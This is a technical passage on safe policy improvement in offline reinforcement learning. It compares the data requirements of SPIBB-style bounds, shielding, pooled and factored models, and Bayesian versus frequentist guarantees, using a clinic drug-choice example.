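In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) derive a similar guarantee for neural networks without using counts. Their learner collects new data from the environment after every update. It also trains a world model, a neural network that compresses each observation into a short description and predicts the next description and reward. The new policy must stay close to the current one. For every action in every state, the new probability divided by the old one must lie between $2-C$ and $C$, where $C$ is slightly above 1.

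Under smoothness conditions on the world model $\bar M$, the improvement then satisfies

$$\rho(\pi) - \rho(\pi_b) \ge \rho(\pi,\bar M) - \rho(\pi_b,\bar M) - \zeta$$

$$\zeta = T\,\big(L_R/\gamma + K L_P\big)\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the current policy, $T$ is the average episode length, and $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the average errors in predicted rewards and next states. $K$ depends on how quickly values change between similar descriptions, and $D$ is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability.

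As in the SPIBB theorem, the true gain is at least the gain in the model minus an allowance for the model's errors. But SPIBB limits the error for each well-observed pair separately, whereas Delgrange and colleagues use the average error over the situations that the current policy visits. This average can be low even if the errors in rare situations are large, so the new policy must not visit those situations much more often. The guarantee therefore requires $D$ to be below $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an action with a probability of 40% can rise to at most about 42% in one update, while strict SPIBB raised the probability of drug C from 30% to 70%.

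Small steps are fine for a learner that can take thousands of them and collect new data after each one, but a clinic with a fixed set of records can take only one. The theorem also uses the true average errors rather than sample estimates, so it has no failure probability $\delta$, although the paper adds a version with confidence bounds.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, removes the incentive to exceed the limit on the ratios but does not strictly enforce it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used online method, does the same. DeepSPI also includes the world model's prediction errors in the quantity it limits this way, so that changes to the compressed descriptions don't push the policy too far.

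A small maze shows why the descriptions matter. Two corridors each end in a cell, and the same move brings a large reward in one cell and a large loss in the other. The old policy never makes that move, so the two cells seem equivalent. PPO learned to treat them as the same cell and reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI distinguished them and reached about 8.

On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and a version of PPO with the same prediction tasks but no limit on their effect. Delgrange and colleagues also tried a variant that trains the policy on trajectories generated by the world model, which is closer to the situation in the theorem. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the methods trained on real trajectories.

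## How much data the baseline-copying guarantee needs

SPIBB's theorem gives a tolerance $\zeta$ for each count threshold $N_\wedge$, but a clinic would rather start from the loss it can accept and work out how many observations of each state-action pair that takes. Since the estimated gain over the baseline is unknown in advance, Wienhöft and colleagues count it as zero and solve for the threshold:

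$$N_\wedge = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}$$

The gridworld that Laroche and colleagues used has 25 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The only reward is 1, for reaching the goal, so $V_{\max} = 1$. For $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 25.6, so each state-action pair must be observed about 33 million times. There are 100 pairs, so the dataset would need at least 3.3 billion moves, and more if the baseline rarely visits some pairs. The clinic has only two states and three drugs, but it would still need about 35 million observations per pair to limit its possible loss to 1 on a scale from 0 to 20.

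### Thresholds in practice

Published experiments with SPIBB use far lower thresholds. Laroche and colleagues mostly used values from 5 to 20, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses 3 and 7. With $N_\wedge = 20$ on the gridworld, where the baseline's performance is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6, the theorem allows a loss of 128, minus the estimated gain. It takes about 328,000 observations per state-action pair to reduce the 128 to 1, which is still the whole range of possible returns.

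In practice, researchers therefore tune $N_\wedge$, and the safety they report is an experimental result that does not follow from the theorem. Laroche and colleagues repeated each experiment 100,000 times and averaged the performance of the worst 1% of runs. On the gridworld, this average stayed above the baseline with $N_\wedge = 20$, and the policies were close to optimal when the datasets were large. With low thresholds and ten trajectories, strict SPIBB was slightly unsafe. On random environments with 50 states and a very good baseline, the relaxed version was also slightly unsafe at low thresholds and became safe as $N_\wedge$ increased.

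But tuning this way requires the true performance of every policy, which a researcher can compute in a simulation but a clinic doesn't have. The clinic would have to borrow a threshold that worked in other environments. It could also test the new policy on held-out patients, as HCPI does, but then it would need importance weights again.

### Where the factors come from

The required number is so large because the proof allows only a tiny error for each pair. To guarantee $\zeta = 0.1$, the estimated probabilities of the next states may differ from the true ones by a total of at most

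$$\epsilon = \frac{\zeta(1-\gamma)}{4V_{\max}} = 0.00125$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ comes from the horizon. An error of $\epsilon$ in one transition changes the expected value of what follows by at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. The proof assumes this happens at every step, always in the same direction. With discounting, the errors add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$ times the error from one step. The number of observations needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so the horizon multiplies that number by 400. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the requirement would be 8.2 million. If longer horizons also raise the largest possible return, $V_{\max}$ contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

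The 4 in the denominator is the product of two factors of 2. One covers errors in the rewards, because the compound actions in SPIBB's proof may yield rewards as large as $V_{\max}$. The other covers errors in comparing the policies, because the model may overestimate the new policy's value and underestimate the baseline's. Squaring the 4 and multiplying by the 2 in the concentration inequality gives the 32 in the formula. If Laroche and colleagues are right that half their error bound would be enough, the requirement falls to a quarter, or 8.2 million. They derive the same figure from a theorem by Petrik and colleagues for ordinary optimisation in the estimated model, but that theorem requires every pair to reach it, including pairs with drugs that nobody prescribes.

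The logarithm accounts for the ways in which the estimates could go wrong. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, each factor contributes a separate part of the 32.8 million observations.

| Factor | What it covers | Observations per pair |
|---|---|---|
| $2^S$ | every set of next states | 22.2 million |
| $SA$ | every state-action pair | 5.9 million |
| $1/\delta$ | the confidence level | 3.8 million |
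| $2$ | errors in the rewards | 0.9 million |

The factor $SA$ comes from the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all 100 pairs. Increasing confidence takes much less additional data than increasing precision. Halving $\delta$ adds 0.9 million observations, while halving $\zeta$ raises the total to 131 million.

The largest part of the requirement comes from bounding the whole distribution over next states. The total error in a distribution is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states, so the proof has to cover every set. With 25 states, there are $2^{25}$ sets, or about 34 million. The logarithm turns $2^S$ into $S \ln 2$, so the requirement grows linearly with the number of states. On the gridworld, a move can end in at most four squares, so nearly all of these sets are irrelevant, but the proof does not assume that the reachable squares are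 known.

### Splitting each outcome into yes-or-no steps

Wienhöft and colleagues reduce this part by replacing each transition with a series of steps that have only two outcomes. In the earlier example, 97 severe patients took the standard drug, and a month later 39 were mild, 49 severe and 9 in hospital. The first step is whether the patient became mild, which happened to 39 of 97. The second applies only to the other 58 patients and is whether they stayed severe, which happened to 49. The estimated probability of hospital is then

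$$\frac{58}{97}\times\frac{9}{58} = \frac{9}{97}$$

which is the same as before. The "not mild" stage is an auxiliary state, in which there is nothing to decide, no reward and no discounting. Every policy therefore has the same performance in the new two-successor model as in the original one, both in the true environment and in the estimated model.

The transformation exists only in the proof. The clinic runs SPIBB on its original data and uses a different formula for $\zeta$ or $N_\wedge$. Each step has two outcomes, so $2^S$ becomes $2^2$. In exchange, the union bound must cover the auxiliary states. There are at most $S^2A$ states in total, so $S^2A^2$ replaces $SA$:

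$$N_\wedge^{\text{2s}} = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{8S^2A^2}{\delta}$$

The number of states now appears only inside the logarithm. For the gridworld, the requirement falls from 32.8 million to 18.3 million. Steps with three outcomes would give the same result, and steps with four or more would give a worse one. The transformation doesn't lower the requirement in very small environments; with four actions, there must be at least seven states.

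A second bound uses the fact that a step with two outcomes has only one unknown probability. With a uniform prior, its posterior is a beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet. The posterior is widest when the observations divide evenly between the outcomes, so the width in that case is sufficient for all others:

$$\zeta^{\beta} = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(1-2I^{-1}_{\delta_T/2}\Big(\frac{N_\wedge}{2}+1,\ \frac{N_\wedge}{2}+1\Big)\right) - \big[\rho(\pi,\hat M)-\rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\big]$$

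Here $\delta_T = \delta/(S^2A^2)$, and $I^{-1}_q$ is the value below which a beta distribution has probability $q$. (The printed theorem omits the 2 before $I^{-1}$, but the paper's lemma and summary include it.) $N_\wedge$ has no closed formula, but a computer can find it by trying values. For the gridworld it is about 13.3 million. This bound is always at least as tight as the first, but its error limits are posterior probabilities under a uniform prior.

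The next table keeps the other settings and varies the number of states. The entries are millions of observations per pair.

| States | Original bound | Two-successor bound | Beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | 18 | 13 |
| 100 | 101 | 22 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 903 | 28 | 22 |

Wienhöft and colleagues say the two-successor bound reduces the data needed by a factor of 10 for about a hundred states, but their formulas give a factor of about 5. They acknowledge that the requirement is still infeasible in practice.

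One step of the new proof also seems doubtful. SPIBB's compound actions last until the learner's next free choice, and the proof counts the auxiliary states among the steps in between. A compound action that begins with the standard drug should therefore have three possible outcomes (the patient is mild, severe or in hospital), but the proof bounds its error as if there were two. Treating the auxiliary steps as separate transitions is also a problem, because later steps have fewer observations (58 instead of 97 in the example) and their errors add up. The data requirement may well grow only logarithmically, but this argument does not fully establish that.

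The experiments used the 25-state gridworld, Wet Chicken (in which a boat should stay close to a waterfall without going over it) and the 376-state Resource Gathering. Wienhöft and colleagues first ran SPIBB with a tuned threshold and calculated the $\zeta$ that the original theorem gives for it. They then ran SPIBB with the lower thresholds for which the new bounds give the same $\zeta$. Across 1,000 runs for each dataset size, the lower thresholds produced good policies from smaller datasets. On the gridworld, the threshold from the beta bound began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. The experiments compare three tuned settings of one algorithm, so they show the practical benefit of a lower threshold but do not test whether the theoretical requirement is right.

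### Pooling data from similar transitions

The bounds so far assume that observations of one state-action pair give no information about any other. Engelen and colleagues drop this assumption for environments in which several pairs depend on the same unknown probabilities. On a slippery grid, a single slip probability may apply to every square, and a robot component may be equally likely to fail in many configurations. The user must know which probabilities are the same but need not know their values.

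The method, parametric SPIBB, adds up the observations of all state-action pairs that share the same list of probabilities. It uses the total both to estimate the transitions and to decide whether a pair is uncertain. On a 5×5 grid where every move slips in the same way, the nine squares away from the edge have 36 pairs whose data can be pooled. Six observations of each make 216, enough for a threshold of 200. With the beta bound, the requirement would fall from 13.3 million observations per pair to about 370,000. The method does not pool data from pairs that share only part of their list, such as two drugs with the same risk of hospitalization but different chances of moving the patient to the mild state.

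Engelen and colleagues tested this with 1,024 random seeds per setting and a threshold of 200. On the gridworld and on a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, parametric SPIBB matched ordinary SPIBB's performance with less than a hundredth of the data. It also helped on the Resource Gathering and Taxi benchmarks.

Pooling also spreads mistakes, because a wrong estimate affects many pairs. In Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and further with parametric SPIBB than with the ordinary version. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors reduced these losses and kept the saving in data. Engelen and colleagues point out that all losses stayed within the allowed $\zeta$, which was about 2,895 in Taxi and 41 in rock-paper-scissors, or 19 with the higher threshold. This is weak reassurance, because at the usual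 discount factors a threshold of 200 or 1,000 allows losses larger than any policy could cause. On the 25-state gridworld with $\gamma = 0.95$, even the beta bound would allow a loss of about 25 with a threshold of 200.

### Removing actions that can't be optimal

A strict copy of the baseline includes its rare bad actions until the data contain enough examples of them. Engelen and colleagues remove some of these actions before looking at the data. The user needs to know the rewards and each action's possible next states, but not their probabilities. For each state, the method computes one value assuming that the worst possible next state always follows the learner's choice, and another assuming that the best one does. If the best possible result of one action is worse than the worst possible result of another action in the same state, no optimal policy uses the first action, so the method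 removes it.

Removing actions in this way reduced the data needed by about a factor of 100 in Taxi and Pac-Man, but removed nothing in the other three environments. In Taxi, combining it with pooled data gave the largest reduction. The worst-case and best-case values can be too crude to rule out an action that is never optimal, so Engelen and colleagues formulated an exact test for a general-purpose logic solver. They consider this test infeasible for now because one solver took six hours to show that a particular state-action pair in the gridworld could not be removed, and another had found no answer after twelve.

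### Factored models

A factored model describes a state by several variables and records which of them influence each other. Suppose ten yes-or-no characteristics describe a patient, which makes 1,024 possible states. Without further structure, the clinic must estimate 1,024 distributions for each drug, each over 1,024 next states. If each characteristic next month depends on only three of this month's, it has one probability for each of the eight combinations of those three, so 80 probabilities describe all the transitions under a drug. Every patient provides information about ten of them, whereas most of the 1,024 states may never occur in the data.

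The assumption is that the clinic knows which characteristics influence which, and that the influences are few. Wienhöft and colleagues credit two 2019 papers by Simão and Spaan with showing that such structural knowledge reduces the data that safe policy improvement needs. The first applies SPIBB to factored environments, and the second learns the structure instead of assuming it. If the assumed structure leaves out a real influence, more data will not correct the resulting error.

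### Shielding from recorded data

SPIBB's guarantee concerns only expected return, and wherever data are scarce the new policy repeats whatever risks the baseline takes. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a guarantee about avoiding unsafe states. The user specifies which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. The method then works as follows:

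1. It estimates the probability of each possible transition and puts an interval around the estimate.
2. For each state and action, it computes the lowest probability, over all models within the intervals, of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. This assumes the safest possible choices afterwards.
3. It allows only actions for which this probability exceeds $1-\theta$, where the user chooses $\theta$.
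4. It removes all other actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.
5. It runs SPIBB with this shielded baseline.

With $N$ observations of a pair, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta_T$ is the failure probability for the whole model divided by the number of possible transitions. All the intervals are then correct with the chosen overall probability. In that case, every action the shield allows really does leave a chance of at least $1-\theta$ of reaching a target safely.

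This does not limit the total risk of the new policy to $\theta$. Suppose $\theta = 0.2$, the unsafe state is being in hospital, and a doctor chooses between two drugs for a patient twice in a row. Each time, one drug carries a 15% risk of hospitalization and the other carries none. The shield allows the risky drug both times, because each time the rest of the treatment could be safe. A policy that prescribes it twice sends 28% of patients to hospital. According to the paper, the method ignores past risk to keep the calculation tractable.

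The experiments covered random environments, Wet Chicken, Frozen Lake (a grid with holes in the ice) and a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states. Each had 1,000 runs per setting, and the baseline was estimated from the data. With small datasets, shielded SPIBB did better than ordinary SPIBB, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It also generally needed less data to perform well, although the paper shows this in graphs and gives no overall factor. In Pac-Man, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

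Some of this advantage comes from information that ordinary SPIBB does not have about unsafe states and possible transitions. In all four environments, unsafe states had negative rewards, so avoiding them also improved the return.

The formal guarantee is weakest on small datasets, where the shield helps most. The random environments have 50 states, four actions and four possible next states for each state-action pair, for a total of 800 transitions. With the paper's overall failure probability of 0.1, three observations of a pair give $\eta \approx 1.27$, so the interval rules out no transition probability. An interval of ±0.05 requires about 1,900 observations of a pair, far fewer than SPIBB's theorem requires but far more than the thresholds of 3 and 7. If no action in a state meets the limit, the theorem does not apply there, and the method allows the action that comes closest and any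 others nearly as good.

The shield also changes SPIBB's improvement guarantee, which is now relative to the shielded baseline. This baseline can perform worse than the original if the original earned high rewards by taking risks. More data can also lower the shielded baseline's performance, because the intervals narrow, more actions pass the fixed limit $\theta$, and the shield again allows the original's riskier actions.

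## What a Bayesian and a frequentist guarantee each promise

HCPI, SPIBB and the percentile methods all limit a failure probability to $\delta$, but they don't all mean the same probability. Write $\pi_D$ for the policy that a method returns from data $D$, and call it a failure if this policy falls short of the baseline by more than $\zeta$. The frequentist guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}_D\big(\rho(\pi_D, M) < \rho(\pi_b, M) - \zeta \;\big|\; M\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for every environment } M$$

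and the Bayesian guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}_M\big(\rho(\pi_D, M) < \rho(\pi_b, M) - \zeta \;\big|\; D\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for the recorded data } D$$

The frequentist guarantee is that, whatever the true environment is, at most a fraction $\delta$ of possible datasets lead to a policy worse than the baseline. The Bayesian guarantee is that, given this dataset and a prior, the policy is worse than the baseline with posterior probability at most $\delta$. Petrik and Russell prove their basic safety theorem in both forms. The two versions are worded almost identically, but the frequentist version uses ambiguity sets built from a concentration inequality, while the Bayesian version uses sets built from a posterior.

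The two guarantees have one consequence in common. Imagine that nature first draws an environment from the prior and then draws a dataset from that environment. There are two ways to add up the total probability of a failure $F$:

$$\int \mathbb{P}(F|M)\,p(M)\,dM \;=\; \mathbb{P}(F) \;=\; \sum_D \mathbb{P}(F|D)\,\mathbb{P}(D)$$

The frequentist guarantee keeps $\mathbb{P}(F|M)$ at or below $\delta$ for every environment $M$, and the Bayesian guarantee keeps $\mathbb{P}(F|D)$ at or below $\delta$ for every dataset $D$. Both therefore keep the probability of failure, averaged over environments drawn from the Bayesian prior, at or below $\delta$. However, a Bayesian rule can still fail much more often than that in individual environments.

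### Good and bad pools of drugs

For example, suppose the standard drug helps 50% of patients, and every new drug helps either 60% or 40%. Each of 1,000 clinics tries a different new drug on ten patients. In a good pool of new drugs, 900 of the 1,000 are better than the standard one, while in a bad pool only 10 are.

A Bayesian clinic knows the composition of its pool and switches if the posterior probability that its drug is worse is at most 5%. Each success multiplies the odds that the drug is better by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and each failure divides them by 1.5. In the good pool, the odds start at 9 to 1. Six successes and four failures raise them to $9 \times 1.5^2 = 20.25$ to 1, which leaves a 4.7% probability that the drug is worse. With five successes and five failures, this probability is still 10%, so the clinic needs at least six successes in ten to switch.

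A frequentist clinic ignores the pool and limits the chance of switching if its drug is worse. If a drug helps 40% of patients, the chance of seven or more successes in ten is 5.5%, and the chance of eight or more is 1.2%, so this clinic needs eight successes to switch. The table shows how many clinics would switch on average.

| Pool | Rule | Switch to a better drug | Switch to a worse drug |
|---|---|---|---|
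| Good | Bayesian | 570 | 17 |
| Good | Frequentist | 151 | 1 |
| Bad | Bayesian | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Frequentist | 2 | 12 |

In the good pool, only 1.7% of all clinics following the Bayesian rule switch to a worse drug. But among the 100 clinics whose alternative drug is worse, 17% switch, which is more than three times $\delta$. A clinic that knew its alternative was worse would not accept this rate, but it would not need a test either.

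In the bad pool, the frequentist guarantee holds, because only about 1% of the clinics with a worse drug switch to it. Yet 12 of the 14 clinics that switch get a worse drug. The Bayesian rule never switches there, because even ten successes in ten do not overcome odds of 99 to 1 against the drug.

If the prior is right, the Bayesian guarantee also covers the policies that a method returns. In the good pool, 2.9% of the 587 clinics that switch get a worse drug, which is below 5%. This property is called calibration over the prior. For instance, among cases in which the posterior probability of harm is 4%, the new policy is harmful in 4%. The frequentist guarantee does not limit the share of returned policies that are harmful, so a method that returns arbitrary policies 5% of the time can satisfy it.

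### One dataset and four tests

In the next example, neither success rate is known. The baseline action succeeded in 500 of 1,000 trials, and a new action succeeded in 60 of 100 trials. The clinic will switch if the new action is better at $\delta = 0.05$ and $\zeta = 0$.

With flat priors, the posterior for the baseline's success rate is Beta(501, 501), with mean 0.500 and standard deviation 0.016. For the new action it is Beta(61, 41), with mean 0.598 and standard deviation 0.048. The difference has mean 0.098 and standard deviation 0.051. It is positive with probability 0.971, so the clinic switches.

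A frequentist test with a normal approximation also starts from the difference in success rates, which is 0.10. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.0515$$

The 95% lower bound on the gain is $0.10 - 1.645 \times 0.0515 \approx 0.015$, so this test accepts the new action too.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a bound for each action, and each bound may fail with probability 0.025. The new action's success rate is then at least $0.6 - \sqrt{\ln 40/200} \approx 0.464$, and the baseline's is at most $0.5 + \sqrt{\ln 40/2000} \approx 0.543$. The new action's lower bound is below the baseline's upper bound, so the clinic keeps the baseline.

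The last test is Bayesian but uses a sceptical Beta(50, 50) prior for the new action. Under this prior, the success rate is very probably between 0.4 and 0.6, and the prior has about the same effect as 100 extra trials with 50 successes. The posterior is Beta(110, 90), with a mean of 0.55. The probability of an improvement is only about 0.90, so the clinic keeps the baseline.

The last column of the table gives the number of trials of the new action each test would need if the action kept succeeding 60% of the time.

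| Test | Result | Decision | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, flat priors | 0.971 probability of improvement | switch | about 75 |
| Normal approximation | gain of at least 0.015 | switch | about 70 |
| Two Hoeffding bounds | 0.464 against 0.543 | keep | about 570 |
| Posterior, sceptical prior | 0.90 probability of improvement | keep | about 145 |

The approximate frequentist test and the flat-prior Bayesian test have almost the same requirement, while the requirements of the two frequentist tests differ by a factor of eight. The sceptical prior roughly doubles the requirement. So whether a clinic uses exact or approximate bounds can matter more than whether it uses Bayesian or frequentist ones.

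Exact guarantees don't have to be this conservative. Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates, also keeps its error rate at or below $\delta$ for every pair of true rates. Here its p-value is about 0.036, low enough to accept the new action. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it covers any outcome between 0 and 1, allows for the worst possible variance, and bounds the two actions separately. Exact bounds for whole policies, such as Thomas and colleagues' truncated bound, also tend to be loose because they have to cover far more kinds of data than two success counts.

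### Searching through many policies

A frequentist test applied to 100 policies needs a correction, such as a separate test set or simultaneous bounds. Searching over the policies doesn't change a Bayesian posterior, so no correction is needed, but only if the model and prior are right.

This matters when there are many alternatives and little data on each. Suppose the standard treatment is known to help 60% of patients, and each of 1,000 alternatives has five recorded uses. With a flat prior, an alternative that succeeded all five times is better than the standard treatment with probability $1 - 0.6^6 \approx 0.953$, so it passes at $\delta = 0.05$.

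If the alternatives' success rates actually follow the flat prior, spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 167 of them will have a perfect record. Only about eight of these are worse than the standard treatment, so a clinic that picks one of the 167 at random has a 4.7% chance of picking a worse treatment, equal to the posterior probability.

Suppose instead that every alternative helps only 30% of patients, so all of them are worse than the standard treatment. The flat-prior rule then fails whenever at least one alternative has a perfect record, which happens with probability $1 - (1-0.3^5)^{1000} \approx 0.91$. A frequentist test with a Bonferroni correction would require 20 successes in 20 uses, so no alternative could pass with five uses.

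A hierarchical prior can reduce this problem by treating the spread of success rates across alternatives as unknown and estimating it from all the data. Petrik and Russell's method also allows such a prior. Under this prior, 5,000 recorded uses with an overall success rate of 30% would imply that nearly all the alternatives are poor and that a perfect record in five uses was luck. The prior then corrects for the search, but the analyst still has to choose a prior that can do this.

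### Looking at the data repeatedly

A clinic whose records keep growing might run the same test every month and switch as soon as the test passes. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and a frequentist test designed for one look needs a correction for it. If a new action is negligibly worse, a normal-approximation test at $\delta = 0.05$ wrongly passes about 5% of the time with one look, but about 17% with ten evenly spaced looks.

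Many authors say that Bayesian methods avoid this problem. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) distinguishes three meanings of this claim. One is that the posterior is the same whether the clinic planned to stop at this point or stopped because the results looked good. The recorded data determine whether the clinic stops, so the probability of stopping given those data is 1 under every hypothesis and cancels out of Bayes' theorem.

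Another meaning is that the posterior stays calibrated. Call the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses the Bayes factor. For any stopping rule, take all the datasets at which collection could stop with a Bayes factor of $c$. Each is $c$ times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so the same is true of the whole group:

$$\frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{Bayes factor} = c \,|\, H_1)}{\mathbb{P}(\text{Bayes factor} = c \,|\, H_0)} = c$$

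The stopping rule affects which datasets belong to the group but not this ratio.

In the third, frequentist meaning, the probability that the test ever wrongly rejects the null hypothesis, at any sample size, is at most a chosen level. Calibration does not imply this. Suppose each clinic testing a drug from the good pool checks its posterior after every patient, with no limit on the number of patients, and switches once the probability that the drug is worse falls to 5% or less. It switches as soon as the drug has two more successes than failures. Every better drug eventually reaches that lead. A worse drug reaches it with probability $(0.4/0.6)^2 \approx 0.44$, compared with 0.17 in a single test after ten patients.

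On average, 900 clinics now switch to a better drug and 44 to a worse one. Of these switches, 4.7% are bad, so the posterior is still calibrated, although nearly half of the clinics with a worse drug now adopt it.

A clinic can also use the Bayes factor to get a frequentist guarantee. If it ignores the pool and switches only when the Bayes factor in favour of the better rate reaches 20, it needs eight more successes than failures. The probability that a worse drug ever reaches this lead is $(0.4/0.6)^8 \approx 0.039$, so the error rate stays below 5% however often the clinic checks the results. However, a better drug takes 40 patients on average to reach a lead of eight, compared with ten for a lead of two.

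A/B tests randomly assign visitors to two versions of a website. In *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, Deng, Lu and Chen (2016) prove that Bayesian testing is valid for these experiments under continuous monitoring if the stopping rule is proper. They add that corrections for continuous monitoring are well established for frequentist tests.

Calibration over the prior is less reassuring if nobody believes the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, examined standard priors that researchers use for convenience. In one simulation, the null hypothesis was that a new fertiliser left the average height of wheat at 1 metre. When they drew the effect from the prior, the posterior odds were accurate, even if they collected data until the odds reached 10 to 1 or they had 25 observations.

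They then fixed the new average at 1.3 metres. The posterior odds were somewhat inaccurate with a fixed sample size and much worse with optional stopping. After an early stop, they were on average significantly higher than the data justified. Other fixed averages gave similar results. A committed Bayesian could reply that posteriors aren't guaranteed to be accurate at a single fixed effect. De Heide and Grünwald answer that this prior was never a realistic description of crops, because it assigns more than 5% probability to a fertiliser adding at least six metres to the average height.

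They also point out that some standard priors depend on the sample size, the design of the experiment or the stopping rule. With these priors, the claim can be false even in its first sense, because a different reason for stopping would have led to a different prior.

### Agreement in large samples

With enough data, the choice of prior makes little difference. Under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the usual estimate, with the usual standard error. The main conditions are that the model is correct, the prior does not rule out the truth, and the number of unknown quantities stays small relative to the data. If the new action had succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, even the sceptical prior would have given a probability of improvement above 0.999.

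A large sample can still contain little information. Suppose the baseline action succeeds 1% of the time and the new one 0.9%, again with 1,000 and 100 trials. The flat-prior rule then accepts the worse action about 7% of the time instead of 5%. A flat prior acts like adding one success and one failure to each action's data. This matters a lot for the new action, which averages less than one real success, but hardly at all for the baseline, which averages about ten.

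In a sequential problem, the total number of records can be huge while many state-action pairs have only a few. If a pair has no data, its posterior is the prior, while a frequentist bound on its transition error is 2, the largest possible value. If a deterministic baseline generated the data, collecting more records never removes this difference, because they add no information about actions the baseline doesn't take. Jia and colleagues fill such gaps with the prior. They contrast this with frequentist methods that take the worst case over all effects the data can't exclude and therefore have to optimise over models and policies together.

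Agreement between the two methods doesn't help if both rely on the same wrong model. If the recorded states omit how long a patient has been ill, and this affects recovery, a posterior over Markov decision processes can concentrate tightly on a wrong answer. Frequentist bounds that rely on the same states, including SPIBB's, can be wrong too. Importance sampling remains valid as long as the clinic knows how likely the behaviour policy was to choose each recorded action.

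### Which kind of guarantee SPIBB gives

Laroche and colleagues write that importance sampling "provides frequentist bounds, while SPIBB provides Bayesian bounds". The first half is right, but their proof does not support the second. It starts from a concentration inequality that Petrik and colleagues also use to construct their ambiguity sets. This inequality treats the true transition probabilities as fixed and the observed frequencies as varying between datasets. It follows that the ambiguity set, which also varies with the dataset, excludes the true environment with probability at most $\delta$. The rest of the proof is algebra that applies to any dataset whose errors are within the inequality's limits. No step uses a prior or posterior, so SPIBB's guarantee is frequentist.

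The Bayesian label probably comes from the percentile criterion that Laroche and colleagues start with, since it uses a posterior probability. They then replace it by requiring the new policy to be good enough in every model of an ambiguity set, which they construct from the same concentration inequality. A set that contains the true model for 95% of datasets need not have a 95% posterior probability of containing it given the dataset at hand.

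The frequentist proof has a small gap of its own, related to optional stopping. The inequality assumes that the number of observations of each state-action pair is fixed in advance, but in recorded trajectories this number can depend on the outcomes. For example, a drug that leaves patients in the severe state will be prescribed to them again in that state, so it will have more observations than a drug that cures them. Making the inequality hold for every possible count up to $n$ would close the gap for a single pair. This would add a factor of $n$ inside the logarithm and so require more data, but the type of guarantee would stay the same.

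The table classifies the main methods by what is random in their guarantees.

| Method | What is random | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| HCPI with the truncated bound | data | frequentist, exact |
| HCPI with the t-test or bootstrap | data | frequentist, approximate |
| SPIBB | data | frequentist |
| SPIBB with the beta bound | transition probabilities, given the data | Bayesian, with a uniform prior |
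| RSVF and percentiles at every step | environment, given the data | Bayesian |

In practice, the choice of $\delta$ can matter more than whether the guarantee is Bayesian or frequentist. Laroche and colleagues ran HCPI with the t-test because they found the exact bound too conservative, and tried values of $\delta$ from 0.1 to 1. A value of 1 gave the best average performance but was strongly unsafe on small datasets. They settled on 0.9, a confidence level of 10%, which allows the test to fail nine times in ten.

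## How much improvement the guarantees give up

Forgone improvement is the gain over the baseline that was available but that a method gives up to keep its guarantee. A method can forgo improvement by keeping the baseline when a better policy exists, or by returning a new policy that is more timid than necessary. Let $g^*$ be the largest available gain, $q$ the probability that the method returns a new policy, and $g$ the average gain of the policies it returns. The average forgone improvement is then

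$$(1-q)\,g^* + q\,(g^*-g)$$

Suppose the best policy would raise the clinic's performance by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method returns a new policy for 60% of datasets, and these policies have an average gain of 0.03. Averaged over all datasets, the method gives up $0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.020$ by keeping the baseline and $0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.012$ by returning policies that improve less than the best one. The total is 0.032, or almost two thirds of the available gain.

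Part of the gap between a safe method's policy and the best policy comes from the lack of data, since no method can reliably find the best policy from a few records. Comparing the safe method with unguarded optimisation on the same data shows how much improvement the guarantee itself gives up. That amount can be negative, because unguarded optimisation sometimes does worse than the baseline.

### How much data it takes to detect a small gain

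The power of a safety test is the probability that it accepts a policy that really is better. Suppose the clinic knows the baseline's value exactly and uses a t-test on $n$ trajectories to check one policy with a true gain of $\Delta$. If the weighted returns have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the test accepts the policy if its estimated gain is at least 1.645 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gain must be another 0.842 standard errors higher, so the clinic needs

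$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

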